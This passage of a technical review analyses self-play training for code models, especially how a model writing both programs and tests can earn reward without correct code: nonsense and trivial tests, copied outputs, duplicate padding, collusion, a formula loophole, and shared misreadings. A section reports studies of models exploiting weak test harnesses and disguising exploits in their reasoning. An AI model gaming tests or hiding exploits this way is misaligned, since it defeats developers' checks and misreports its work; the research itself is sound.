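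The remedy, which Choi and colleagues call anchoring, uses a pool of 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from the training tasks. Some of the time, the model practises on a reference bug instead of one it invented. It also earns a small bonus for inventing bugs that resemble those in the pool. To calculate the bonus, a separate model converts each edit into a list of numbers representing its content, and the system compares that list with the lists for the five most similar reference edits.

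| Repair rate (%) by source of bug | Before training | Plain self-play | Anchored self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| People editing a model's attempt | 30.8 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

Anchoring raised the average by 7.0 points over plain self-play. Most of that gain came from bugs made by models. On bugs planted by people, the gain was 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks, even though drift was expected to do the most harm there. Practising on reference bugs alone raised the average only to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus alone raised it only to 30.9%, so the method seems to need both.

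The table also shows plain self-play ahead of the untrained model on every source, with no obvious sign of drift. That may be because Choi and colleagues picked the reported checkpoints by their scores on separate validation tasks, which would tend to favour checkpoints from before the decline. In another comparison in the paper, plain self-play repaired only 31.7% of the bugs that people planted, half the figure in the table. If that comparison used later checkpoints, drift did a lot of harm. The same comparison included a version with separate weights for the two roles, which did no better, so sharing weights probably doesn't cause the drift.

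Part of the 7.0 points may come from practising on the same kinds of bugs that the benchmark contains. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs, anchored self-play repaired 60.3% and plain self-play 58.7%. When Choi and colleagues trained on bugs from DebugBench instead, the anchored model reached 66.3% on held-out DebugBench problems, while plain self-play stayed at 58.7%. Anchoring helps most when the developer already has examples of the bugs the model will face.

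### Steering towards useful tasks

Later systems also bring real data back into the loop, but they use it to decide which tasks are worth practising. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) extended Absolute Zero with 146 real competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could not solve even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model reads one of these problems and writes an easier version, which the system keeps if the model solves it in 30% to 70% of attempts. The model then writes a harder version of the easy problem, without seeing the original, and the system keeps it if the success rate is 10% to 50%.

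The GASP model solved 33.7% of 216 later problems at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero's published model and 33.1% for a model trained the ordinary way on real problems. The 2.5-point lead over Absolute Zero is five or six problems, and Jana and colleagues picked their best checkpoints using the same 216 problems. Across three training runs, GASP also solved 11 of the 146 hard problems, with 100 attempts at each. Absolute Zero's model solved none, but Jana and colleagues had already removed every problem it could solve.

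Tasks in GASP come with a written description, but the loop still can't check it. One invented problem asks for the largest connected open area in a grid that "may have diagonal connections between cells", but doesn't explain when diagonal neighbours count. The model's own program determines the correct answer, so a solver that interprets the description differently fails unless it can infer the rule from the example outputs.

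In software repair, the model often learns nothing from the invented tasks. In the *SWE-growth* experiments, Liang and colleagues looked at 63 invented bugs with four repair attempts each. All four attempts failed on 47 of the bugs and all four succeeded on 3, which left only 13 with the mixed results that GRPO needs. SWE-growth therefore has a second, stronger model, which is not itself trained, attempt the same bugs. If the model in training never repairs a bug but the stronger one does so at least twice in four attempts, the model in training learns by imitating the successful repairs. Reinforcement learning then concentrates on bugs that the model repairs only some of the time, and less often than the stronger model does. The injector, which creates the bugs, is rewarded for producing either kind.

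SWE-growth, which adds a stronger model to self-play, raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for self-play alone. Much of the gain may come from having a better model to copy. Training the smaller model to imitate the stronger one on ordinary tasks, without self-play, reached 30.8%, and repeated evaluations of the same model varied by about a point. The two approaches differed more on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks not used in training. Imitation alone lowered the score from 11.0% to 9.8%, while SWE-growth raised it to 17.2%.

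Socratic-SWE chooses tasks based on what the model gets wrong. A separate model reads records of earlier repair attempts and lists recurring failures and successful habits, and the task-writer writes new tasks that target them. Each task must refer to code that exists, run reliably, have at least one valid repair, and include tests that distinguish the broken code from the repaired code. The task-writer receives a higher reward when training on its task would change the weights in roughly the same direction as training on a fixed set of trusted tasks. This measures usefulness more directly than the repair rate does, but it depends on how well the trusted tasks represent the work the model will do.

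After three rounds, Xiao and colleagues' model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.0% for their version of Self-play SWE-RL. Without the list of failures and habits, it solved only 46.2%, so the trusted tasks alone can't explain the lead. Both methods had nearly levelled off by the fifth round, at 52.0% and 48.0%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of codebases, in which the task-writer finds less and less new material.

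## How can the model earn reward without writing correct code?

Reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more likely, and in a unified loop, useless tests or wrong programs can score better than useful work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Most opportunities for reward hacking come from the tester's reward, and the formula for that reward determines which kind of useless test scores best.

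The table shows the scores of the four tests from the running example under four reward rules. It also includes t5, the nonsense test `f([1,2,3]) == 99`, which programs A, B and C all fail.

| Test | Share of programs that pass | Share of programs that fail | 1 if program B passes | CURE's reward, with trusted tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t1 (valid, weak) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| t2 (valid, catches B and C) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
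| t3 (invalid, suits B and C) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | −2 |
| t4 (`assert True`) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| t5 (nonsense) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column puts t2 first, and it needs trusted tests to identify A as the correct program.

### Trivial tests and impossible tests

Suppose a test's reward is the share of programs that pass it. If a share c of the programs is correct, a valid test that catches every wrong program earns c, while t4, which every program passes, earns 1. The gap grows as the coder gets weaker. If the coder solves a task in a fifth of its attempts, the valid test earns 0.2.

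Rewarding validity instead of passing removes part of the problem, because t1, t2 and t4 then all earn 1. But the tester also has to predict the expected output. If the tester is right 95% of the time on easy inputs and 60% of the time on hard ones, easy tests still earn more on average. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding validity alone in Code-A1, which trains a separate tester and checks its tests against a reference solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter tester ended up writing trivial tests, and the coder's rewards rose even though the tests didn't challenge it.

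Now suppose the reward is the share of programs that fail the test. A perfect valid test earns 1 − c and t5 earns 1, so the gap between them grows as the coder improves. Once every program is correct, no valid test earns anything. The best-scoring test can also look reasonable. For example, `f([5,5]) == None` checks a case that the task doesn't specify, and all three programs fail it.

Wang and colleagues tried this extreme too, rewarding the tester only for making programs fail. They replaced wrong expected outputs with the reference solution's, so a test like t5 would have been corrected. Training was still unstable, and the product of test accuracy and mutation score rose only from 3.63% to 3.94%. It reached 7.14% when the reward weighted validity and difficulty equally.

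### A loophole in ZeroCoder's printed formula

ZeroCoder rewards a test for agreeing with a selected solution and adds the test's mutation score, multiplied by a weight λ. In the formula Fan and colleagues print, the second term doesn't depend on the first, so a test receives the weighted mutation score even if the selected solution fails it.

The selected solution and all its faulty copies fail t5, so t5 earns nothing for agreement but gets the full mutation score, for a reward of λ. With program A as the selected solution, the rewards are:

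| Test | Start, λ = 1.0 | End, λ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t5, which rejects everything | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| t4, which rejects nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A valid test that rejects a fifth of the copies | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| t1, which rejects two thirds | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| t2, which rejects all the copies but not A | 2.00 | 2.50 |

A valid test with mutation score m earns 1 + λm. The nonsense test therefore earns more whenever

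m < 1 − 1/λ

The threshold is 0 at the start, 0.2 halfway through and 1/3 at the end. At the start, t5 can at best tie with a valid test that rejects none of the copies. By the end, it scores higher than any valid test that rejects fewer than a third of them. It never scores higher than t1 or t2 in this example, so it is the best choice only when the tester can't write a reasonably demanding test.

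The formula also penalizes ordinary mistakes only lightly, which may matter more in practice than deliberate nonsense. Suppose a test on a difficult input would reject half of the copies if its expected output were right. If that output is wrong, A fails the test and every copy probably does too. The correct version of the test earns 1.50 at the start of training and 1.75 at the end, while the wrong version earns 1.00 and then 1.50. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore halves, although the schedule is meant to demand harder tests only after the tester has learned to write valid ones.

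The paper's text doesn't describe a rule that denies a test any mutation score unless the selected solution passes it, but the results suggest that the evaluation code may have one. The printed evaluation formula also counts every failure by a faulty copy, including failures on invalid tests. Before training, only 17.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench tests were valid. The reference solution failed the other 82.5%, and the faulty copies, which are only slightly altered, would fail nearly all of those too. The printed formula should therefore give a mutation score near 80%, but the reported score is 3.0%. Counting only valid tests would explain the difference, and Wang and colleagues say that another test-writing benchmark, UnLeakedTestBench, does this. The training code may apply the same rule, and the released code would show whether it does.

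Nonsense tests did not take over in the trained models. If a tester had learned to write t5, almost none of its tests would be valid. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of valid LiveCodeBench tests fell from 84.4% to between 68.4% and 75.2% under three of the four selector settings, while mutation scores rose from 6.2% to about 19–20%. A weak penalty for wrong answers would produce this pattern, but so would a tester trying harder inputs, whose outputs are harder to predict. Under the fourth setting, CodeT, validity rose to 91.3%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rose from 17.5% to at least 64.7% under every setting.

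Multiplying the mutation score by the agreement term would close the loophole. t5 would earn 0, and t1 and t2 would keep the rewards shown above. But the agreement term depends on which solution the selector picks. If it picked B, t2 would earn 0 and t3 would keep its full reward.

An occasional test like t5 does limited harm to the coder's training. Every program fails it, so it does not change whether A or B passes more tests. If the tester wrote only tests like this, all programs would earn the same reward and the coder would stop learning, but it would not learn to write wrong programs. A test like t3 is worse because it favours particular wrong programs.

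### Tests copied from the program's output

A white-box tester can produce t3 by tracing program B on [5,5,3] and using B's output as the expected answer. B passes every test made this way, even when its output is wrong for the task. If a test earns reward when the candidate program passes it, copying the program's output is therefore the safest strategy. On this input, the correct test, t2, earns nothing because B fails it.

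Copying the candidate program's output into the test can also be the best strategy when a reference solution decides which tests are valid. Copying has the higher expected reward whenever the program's output is more likely to be right than the tester's own answer. Lin and colleagues found Llama 3.1 8B better at writing code than tests, so copying would have earned it more reward than working out the answers if its programs did as well on the inputs it chose for its tests as on the trusted ones. The copied tests would be more accurate on average but could never catch a bug in the program they came from. A reward for validity therefore needs a second part for exposing bugs, such as the credit ReVeal gives a test when the next program improves.

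The closest measurement of how copied answers affect training comes from output prediction. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote one-sentence specifications, each with a program and one call to it, and the system ran each program to get the answer. Separately, the model saw only the specification and the call, and predicted the output eight times. Training used the predictions that matched the program's output, from tasks where one to seven of the eight matched.

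In the first round, the program's answer followed the misreading on all 431 tasks of this kind that Chauhan and colleagues could check. After three rounds, the model gave the true answer in at most 3% of its samples on separate test questions, in all four runs. It gave the true answer in 23% to 58% of samples when the original model, without the planted error, wrote the program that supplied the answer.

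Chauhan and colleagues say the first result follows almost automatically from the setup, because running a program shows only what it does, not what it should do. They also planted the error themselves, and the model got no reward for spreading it. The experiment therefore measures the damage from copied answers, not whether reward would lead a tester to copy them. They chose output prediction because, when a model writes code, a wrong solution can still pass if it is based on the same misreading of the task as the program that produced the expected answer.

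### Padding with duplicates

Repeating a test can raise the reward, depending on how the formula combines the results for a suite. If CURE's rewards were summed over a suite, writing t2 twice would earn 4 instead of 2 without catching another bug. If the reward is the share of valid tests, repeating the test most likely to be valid gives the highest expected reward. With the accuracies assumed earlier, the expected share is 0.95 for five copies of an easy test and 0.60 for five different hard tests.

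Code-A1 counters this by counting repeats as invalid, which cuts the expected validity of the five copies to 0.19, and by fixing the number of tests at five, so the tester can't submit just one safe test. The code printed in the paper detects repeats by comparing the text of the tests, so it would accept both `f([1,2,3]) == 2` and `f([2,3,4]) == 3`, although both check the same thing and program B passes both. CoVer's comparison of pass/fail columns can catch near-copies like these.

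Scoring each test separately, as CURE does, avoids the sum but does not penalize repetition. If t2 has the highest reward, the model earns the most by writing t2 in all 16 samples, even though 15 of the copies add no information.

In a loop without trusted tests, duplicate tests also act as extra votes. A and B each pass three of the four original tests. A second copy of t3 gives B four passes and A three, so MaxPass picks the wrong program. A second copy of t2 has the opposite effect. The tester's most frequent answer can therefore determine which program the coder learns to write, even if that answer is a repeated mistake.

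### Bad solutions that help the tester

The coder can also make the tester's job easier. Suppose tests earn reward when the candidate program passes them, and the program returns 0 for every list. The tester can then write `f([5,5,3]) == 0`, or use any other list, and be certain that the program will pass. Both roles earn full reward without either finding the second largest value.

Rewarding the tester for finding bugs creates a different problem if the program receives credit for the tester's success. Let a program earn its pass rate on the trusted tests t1 and t2, plus a bonus w when a valid test exposes a bug in it. The best available payoffs are:

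- A earns 1, because no valid test fails it.
- B earns 0.5 + w, because t2 exposes it.
- C earns w, because it fails both tests.

If w is greater than 0.5, B earns more than A. Training would then favour partly correct programs with a bug the tester can find.

ReVeal has no such bonus, because it never credits a program for later tests. Under this rule, the three programs would earn 1, 0.5 and 0. The tester still reads the program and can be influenced by it, but the coder no longer gains from that influence.

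### Does sharing weights cause self-collusion?

Wang and colleagues expect self-collusion when one model writes both the code and the tests. The model can write weak tests that its own code passes, and the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak tests. Whether it does depends on the relative sizes of the reward and the penalty.

Code-A1's reward formulas serve as an example, with validity and difficulty weighted equally and no stored tests from earlier rounds. The coder earns the pass rate p. For a valid test, the tester earns 0.5 for validity and 0.5(1 − p) for difficulty. The total is

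p + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − p) = 1 + 0.5p

The total rises with the pass rate, so a model trained on it would earn the most by writing valid tests that its programs pass. Program B with the weak test t1 earns 1.5 in total, as much as program A with t2. Program B earns only 1.0 with t2, which reveals its bug.

But adding the rewards is a choice in the training algorithm, and sharing weights does not require it. Write R_s for the reward of a solution s and R_t for the reward of a test t. Let g_s and g_t be the changes to the weights that make s and t more likely. Using the total to update everything the model wrote gives

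(R_s + R_t)(g_s + g_t)

while crediting each role only for its own reward gives

R_s g_s + R_t g_t

The first expression contains two extra terms. The term R_s g_t makes a test more likely when the solution earns reward, which favours lenient tests. The term R_t g_s makes a solution more likely when the test earns reward, which can favour the flawed programs described above.

Shared and separate credit produce different advantages in GRPO. Suppose the model writes programs A and B and tests t1 and t2, and the system runs all four program-test pairs. With shared credit, each pair has one total reward, and the table gives each program's or test's advantage averaged over its two pairs. With separate credit, the programs form one group and the tests another.

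| Credit | Program A | Program B | Weak test t1 | Discriminating test t2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared, one advantage per pair | +0.58 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Separate, one group per role | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Both methods favour the correct program at this point. Separate credit also makes the tester more likely to write t2, but shared credit makes it less likely to. Once the tester writes only t1, A and B earn the same reward, and the coder's training no longer favours A.

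The incentive to collude therefore comes from training both roles on their total reward, even if the roles are separate models. A single model doesn't have this incentive if each role has its own advantages, as in CURE and ZeroCoder. A lenient test also earns no credit for raising the coder's rewards in later rounds, because each update uses only the rewards from its own round.

Some risks remain even when the two roles receive separate credit. A formula that directly rewards agreement, as one part of ZeroCoder's does, favours tests that suit the selected solution, even if another model writes those tests. Training one role also changes the other through their shared weights, though no reward pushes that change toward lenient tests. The two roles can also make the same mistake without any incentive to do so.

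There is little direct evidence for self-collusion. Wang and colleagues support their claim by citing *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which studied models that tamper with their own reward, not models that write their own tests. Their one-model baseline is black-box, so it can't show what happens when the tester sees the code. A limited search found no experiment that measured collusion in a single white-box model trained on its own tests without outside checks.

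ReVeal comes closest to this setup. The same model writes the programs and the tests, and it sees its program when it writes the tests. Its tests still became more accurate during training, so this arrangement does not always lead to collusion. However, ReVeal checked the tests against a reference solution and gave the programs no credit for passing them, which blocked the two main routes to collusion.

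*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes an analogous setup without outside checks, in which one model wrote answers and its own judgments of them served as the reward. Over five rounds, the judge's average score stayed near 0.9, while accuracy on held-out questions barely changed (a gain of 0.024, with an uncertainty of 0.035). In one comparison, the share of wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted rose from 65.1% to 90.6%.

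The judge in that experiment scored how plausible an answer looked and ran no code, so it was easier to fool than a test with a fixed expected output. Judges from other model families also began accepting wrong answers, which suggests that the answers had become more convincing in general, rather than that two roles with the same weights had learned to collude. Researchers could test for self-collusion directly by training the same white-box model once with shared credit and once with separate credit, then checking its self-written tests against hidden trusted ones.

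### What models learn from gaming supplied tests

There is more evidence about models that learn to cheat on tests they did not write. In these experiments, researchers supply the tests, and the model gets the test harness (the software that runs the tests and reports the results) to record a pass for a program that doesn't solve the task. Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in November 2025, using coding environments from production training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid's team found that reinforcement learning can bring out exploits a model already knows about, and observed misaligned reasoning behind answers that looked safe.

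In a follow-up, Hu and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps each on difficult competition problems. They rewarded the models mainly for passing a harness with known weaknesses. A stricter evaluator, which never affected the reward, called each program's function directly in a separate process and compared the outputs.

When the instructions described the exploits, pass rates rose on the weak harness but stayed near zero on the strict one. Instructions that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. In a second version, the models learned about the testing environment from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and the later instructions didn't mention cheating. All four models still learned to exploit the harness. Two hid or disguised the exploit in their written reasoning almost every time, and the other two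 did so about 30% of the time.

The habit can also spread through shared code to models that have not had this training, though how much it spreads depends heavily on the model. Hu and colleagues gave other models passing programs from a trained 14-billion-parameter model as references for new tasks. With three references, 51.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs contained a confirmed exploit, and with ten, 84.9% did. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

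In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) studied how a model first learns to hack tests. Their environment scores each attempt by whether the tests pass and, separately, by whether the answer is mathematically correct. The model learned test hacking even when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed it, and the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Further training amplified it and spread it to other domains. This is a reason for caution with systems like Sol-Ver that fine-tune a model on its own passing programs, because a filter that checks only for passes would also keep programs that bypassed the tests.

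Other results suggest that the habit spreads less widely. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b in exploitable coding environments, then measured cheating on ImpossibleBench. The benchmark's tests contradict its task descriptions, so a program can pass only by cheating or by treating the tested cases specially. The cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the benchmark's competition problems, but only slightly on its software-repair tasks and on a separate set of mostly text-based tasks. The researchers also tried first training the model to follow a set of written principles, including one against gaming evaluations. It still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, but continued to cheat less than the original model on the text-based ones.

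*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a possible remedy for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. The remedy was to teach the model that exploiting tests is compatible with good behaviour, so that learning to exploit them would not change how it behaved elsewhere. Llama 3.3 70B was trained first on about 56,000 synthetic documents with this message, then on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

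None of these experiments shows that writing weak tests for oneself has the same effect. A tester that drifts toward `assert True` is following the reward formula, and nobody has told it that this is cheating. But a unified loop can create the conditions that ImpossibleBench creates on purpose. If the tester writes t3 and the coder must pass it, a correct program earns less reward than one that gives the wrong answer. The coder could also treat that input as a special case, but only if it can see the test and not just the task description.

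A unified loop can also have a weak harness. A program that bypassed the harness would pass all four of the original tests, while A and B each pass three, so both MaxPass and CodeT would select it as the most likely correct solution. Passing all four would also reveal the bypass, because t2 and t3 require different outputs for the same input and no genuine solution can pass both.

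## What if the solution and the test share the same mistake?

Giving each role its own credit removes the incentive to collude, but it does not prevent shared errors, where the model misreads the task the same way in both roles. A training loop without trusted tests can reward these errors.

Program B could arise in two ways. The model may interpret the task correctly but leave out the call to `set`. When the same model writes a test for [5,5,3], it will probably produce t2, with 3 as the expected output. Or the model may interpret "second largest distinct value" as the second item from the end of the sorted list. It then produces t3, with 5 as the expected output. Self-written tests can catch the first kind of mistake, but if the model misinterprets the task when writing both the program and the tests, more tests only add support for B.

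### How the wrong program wins the vote

Suppose the coder samples five programs, three copies of B and two of A, and the tester writes t1 to t4. A and B each pass three tests, so they tie under MaxPass. CodeT multiplies the number of tests passed by the number of programs that agree, so B's group scores 9 and A's scores 6. If selected programs get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, each copy of B has an advantage of +0.82 and each copy of A has −1.22. If the tester never writes t2, which A passes and B fails, MaxPass picks B as well.

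The tester's update also reinforces the mistake. When B is the selected solution, ZeroCoder's formula scores t3 higher than t2. At the start of training, their advantages within the group of four tests are +0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes B more common and t2, the only test that shows B is wrong, less common.

The mutation score can't correct this because the faulty copies are copies of B. Changing B's index from −2 to −3 makes it return 3 on [5,5,3], so t3 rejects that copy and looks like a discriminating test. A is also only one edit away from B, so a mutation tool that added the missing call to `set` would treat A as a third faulty copy. Rejecting A, the correct program, would then raise t3's mutation score from 1/2 to 2/3, while t2's would fall to 1/3.

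Voting on the expected output, as *CoSPlay* does, can make a common misreading even more common. Suppose the model predicts 5 for [5,5,3] 70% of the time and 3 the rest of the time. If three of four predictions must match, the vote produces t3 (expecting 5) in about 65% of cases and t2 (expecting 3) in about 8%, so odds of roughly 2 to 1 become roughly 8 to 1. *CoSPlay* also acknowledges that a test every program fails may be valid and expose a bug they all share, but its last step replaces such tests because they are more likely to be wrong.

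A better selector would not solve the problem if it still used only the execution matrix. Suppose the task had been to return the second largest value with repeats counted. B would be correct, t3 would be valid and t2 invalid, but the programs and tests would produce the same matrix. The selector would therefore make the same choice for both tasks and be wrong on one of them.

### When more tests make the choice worse

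In CURE's theorem, μ is the number of points by which a correct solution is expected to lead an incorrect one per test. Suppose that on some task only 40% of the self-written tests are correct, and that the incorrect solution passes half of the correct tests and half of the incorrect ones. Then p_u = 0.4 and p_01 = p_00 = 0.5, so

μ = 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1

On average, the correct solution falls one point further behind with every ten tests. If a coin toss settles ties, the correct solution wins 45% of the time with one test, about 28% with 16 tests, and about 8% with 100.

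A p_00 of 0.5 is much higher than the 9.1% average for CURE's trained 14-billion-parameter model. But when the coder and tester share a misreading, a wrong program matches a wrong test because of that misreading rather than by coincidence. B passes every test whose expected output is based on the same reading of the task as B.

This is why the assumption of independence is the theorem's weak point in a unified loop. Sampling tests separately makes some errors independent, such as an arithmetic slip that may appear in one sample but not the next. But every sample comes from the same weights and task description, so a tendency to misread the task affects all of them. *CoSPlay* describes such analyses, including CURE's, as relying on idealised assumptions of independence, and adopts the same assumptions for its own theorem.

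Suppose μ is 0.46 on 80% of tasks and −0.1 on the other 20%, where the model tends to misread the description. More tests bring the success rate close to 100% on the first group and close to 0% on the second, so overall accuracy levels off at 80%. Applying the theorem to the average μ, about 0.35, would wrongly suggest that enough tests make the right choice almost certain.

Trusted tests give CURE some protection during training. In a loop without them, there is no way to tell whether μ is positive or negative on a particular task.

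### Programmers working apart make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. Some advocates also proposed testing two versions against each other on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever the two agreed. Like a unified loop, this avoids having to work out trusted answers.

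*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

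Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99% of the inputs. Even so, as many as eight programs failed on the same input, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, in a conclusion that Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that people tend to make the same mistakes there, such as mishandling boundary conditions. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

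*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on language models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, and the expected outputs came from human-written solutions. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. If two of the remaining programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the T tests for a problem, and their failures are independent, the expected number of tests that both fail is F₁F₂/T. On average, 65.9% of the pairs for a problem had significantly more joint failures than that, rising to 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

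These shared failures make voting much less useful. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that improvement.

These figures don't directly measure how often a wrong program would pass a wrong test. Two programs can fail the same difficult test for unrelated reasons and return different answers, but B passes t3 only because its wrong answer matches the expected one. But when Nogueira and colleagues inspected failing programs by hand, they found that even different patterns of failure often had the same cause.

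### Tests that follow the code

A model that sees the program while writing tests can copy its mistake, even if it would have understood the task correctly on its own. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) measured how well model-written tests rank solutions of different quality. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote a range of correct and faulty solutions, and other models wrote ten tests. All the models did significantly worse when the prompt included a solution, even with a warning that it "may or may not be correct". Their tests still tended to match that solution.

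*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the same effect on models' own mistakes. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten solutions to every task in three Python benchmarks. For each task, the researchers took the programs that gave wrong outputs but failed no more than half of the trusted tests, and kept the one whose fault was hardest to find. The model then wrote tests for it. A test counted as detecting the fault only if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed.

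Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. Tests the model wrote just after the faulty program, in the same conversation, detected about 14%. In a fresh conversation, adding the code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description then lowered it by only another 1.9 points, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code once they had it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their tests afterwards did not remove the gap.

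The problem seems to lie more in the expected outputs than in the inputs. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test's input made the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently, whatever output the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often did worst on this measure, even though they detected the most faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives an example of a wrong expected output. When given correct code, a model wrote a test requiring a result to be true, but when given a buggy version of the same code, it wrote one requiring the result to be false.

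Black-box test writing avoids this copying, but it still missed about three quarters of the faults in the Konstantinou experiment. Not all of those misses came from shared misreadings. The experiment used faults chosen because few inputs expose them, and many tests probably never used those inputs.

Misreadings cause many invalid tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by language models. Of these, 28 expected behaviour that the description didn't specify, and in another 15 the model had misunderstood what the function should do. These counts don't show how often a model made the same misreading in its programs, which is what matters when one model writes both the programs and the tests.

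### Checking with the same model or another one

Most studies of how well models check their own work ask for a verdict on an answer instead of a test. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, evaluated 37 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and general knowledge, none of which involved writing code. A model solved each problem, and then either the same model or another judged whether the answer was correct. They measured the benefit as

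gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and the checker accepts 90% of the correct answers. If it also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 77% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 3 points. Shared errors cause the second situation, because a checker that makes the same mistakes as the model accepts the wrong answers those mistakes produce.

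Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Shared mistakes may not explain all of the small gain from self-checking, however. Qwen3 models, for example, already checked their work while solving in 96% of their outputs, which left less for a second check to catch.

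A result from medicine is another reason not to treat agreement as a sign of correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten frontier models to produce something with a given property, then to judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. This is a correlation across only ten models, and the models wrote no code.

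In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether adding a second model as a reviewer helps find errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer, not from using a different model. On the ten pieces of code, Opus did better than GPT-5.4 with the same prompt, scoring 40.7% against 29.8% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms.

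This experiment provides little evidence about shared misreadings, even on code. Song had errors inserted into finished work, so the original model had not made them while attempting the task. A model may easily spot a planted bug and still overlook its own misunderstanding. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and some records of the original model's reviews can't be checked against its raw output.

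Different models often make the same mistakes too, which limits how much a second model can help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for whether the same developer made both models.

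The 60% figure probably doesn't carry over to code, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers and a program can go wrong in many ways. Nogueira and colleagues found that on code, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones. This seems to contradict the trend Kim and colleagues report, but one study counted identical wrong answers and the other failures on the same test. Both found that different models fail together more than chance would predict. Using a different model as the tester should therefore reduce shared errors but not remove them. A tester trained to find faults might do better than the checkers in these studies, which had no such training.

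### When is a test easier to write than a program?

Shared errors matter less if a test is much easier to write than a program, since the tester needs the correct output for only one input and can choose that input. A model that can't write a general route-finding program may still find the shortest route between four towns by listing every route. A mistake in its program's algorithm is then unlikely to appear in the test.

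This works best when the description is clear and a small input is enough to expose the error. It works less well in three situations:

- **The description is easy to misread.** Finding the answer for [5,5,3] takes almost no calculation, but the tester still has to know what "distinct" means. A small input makes the arithmetic easier without making the wording any clearer.
- **The bug appears only on large or unusual inputs.** *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that models had trouble writing inputs at the largest permitted sizes and inputs with a tightly constrained structure. Some problems ended up with no usable tests at all.
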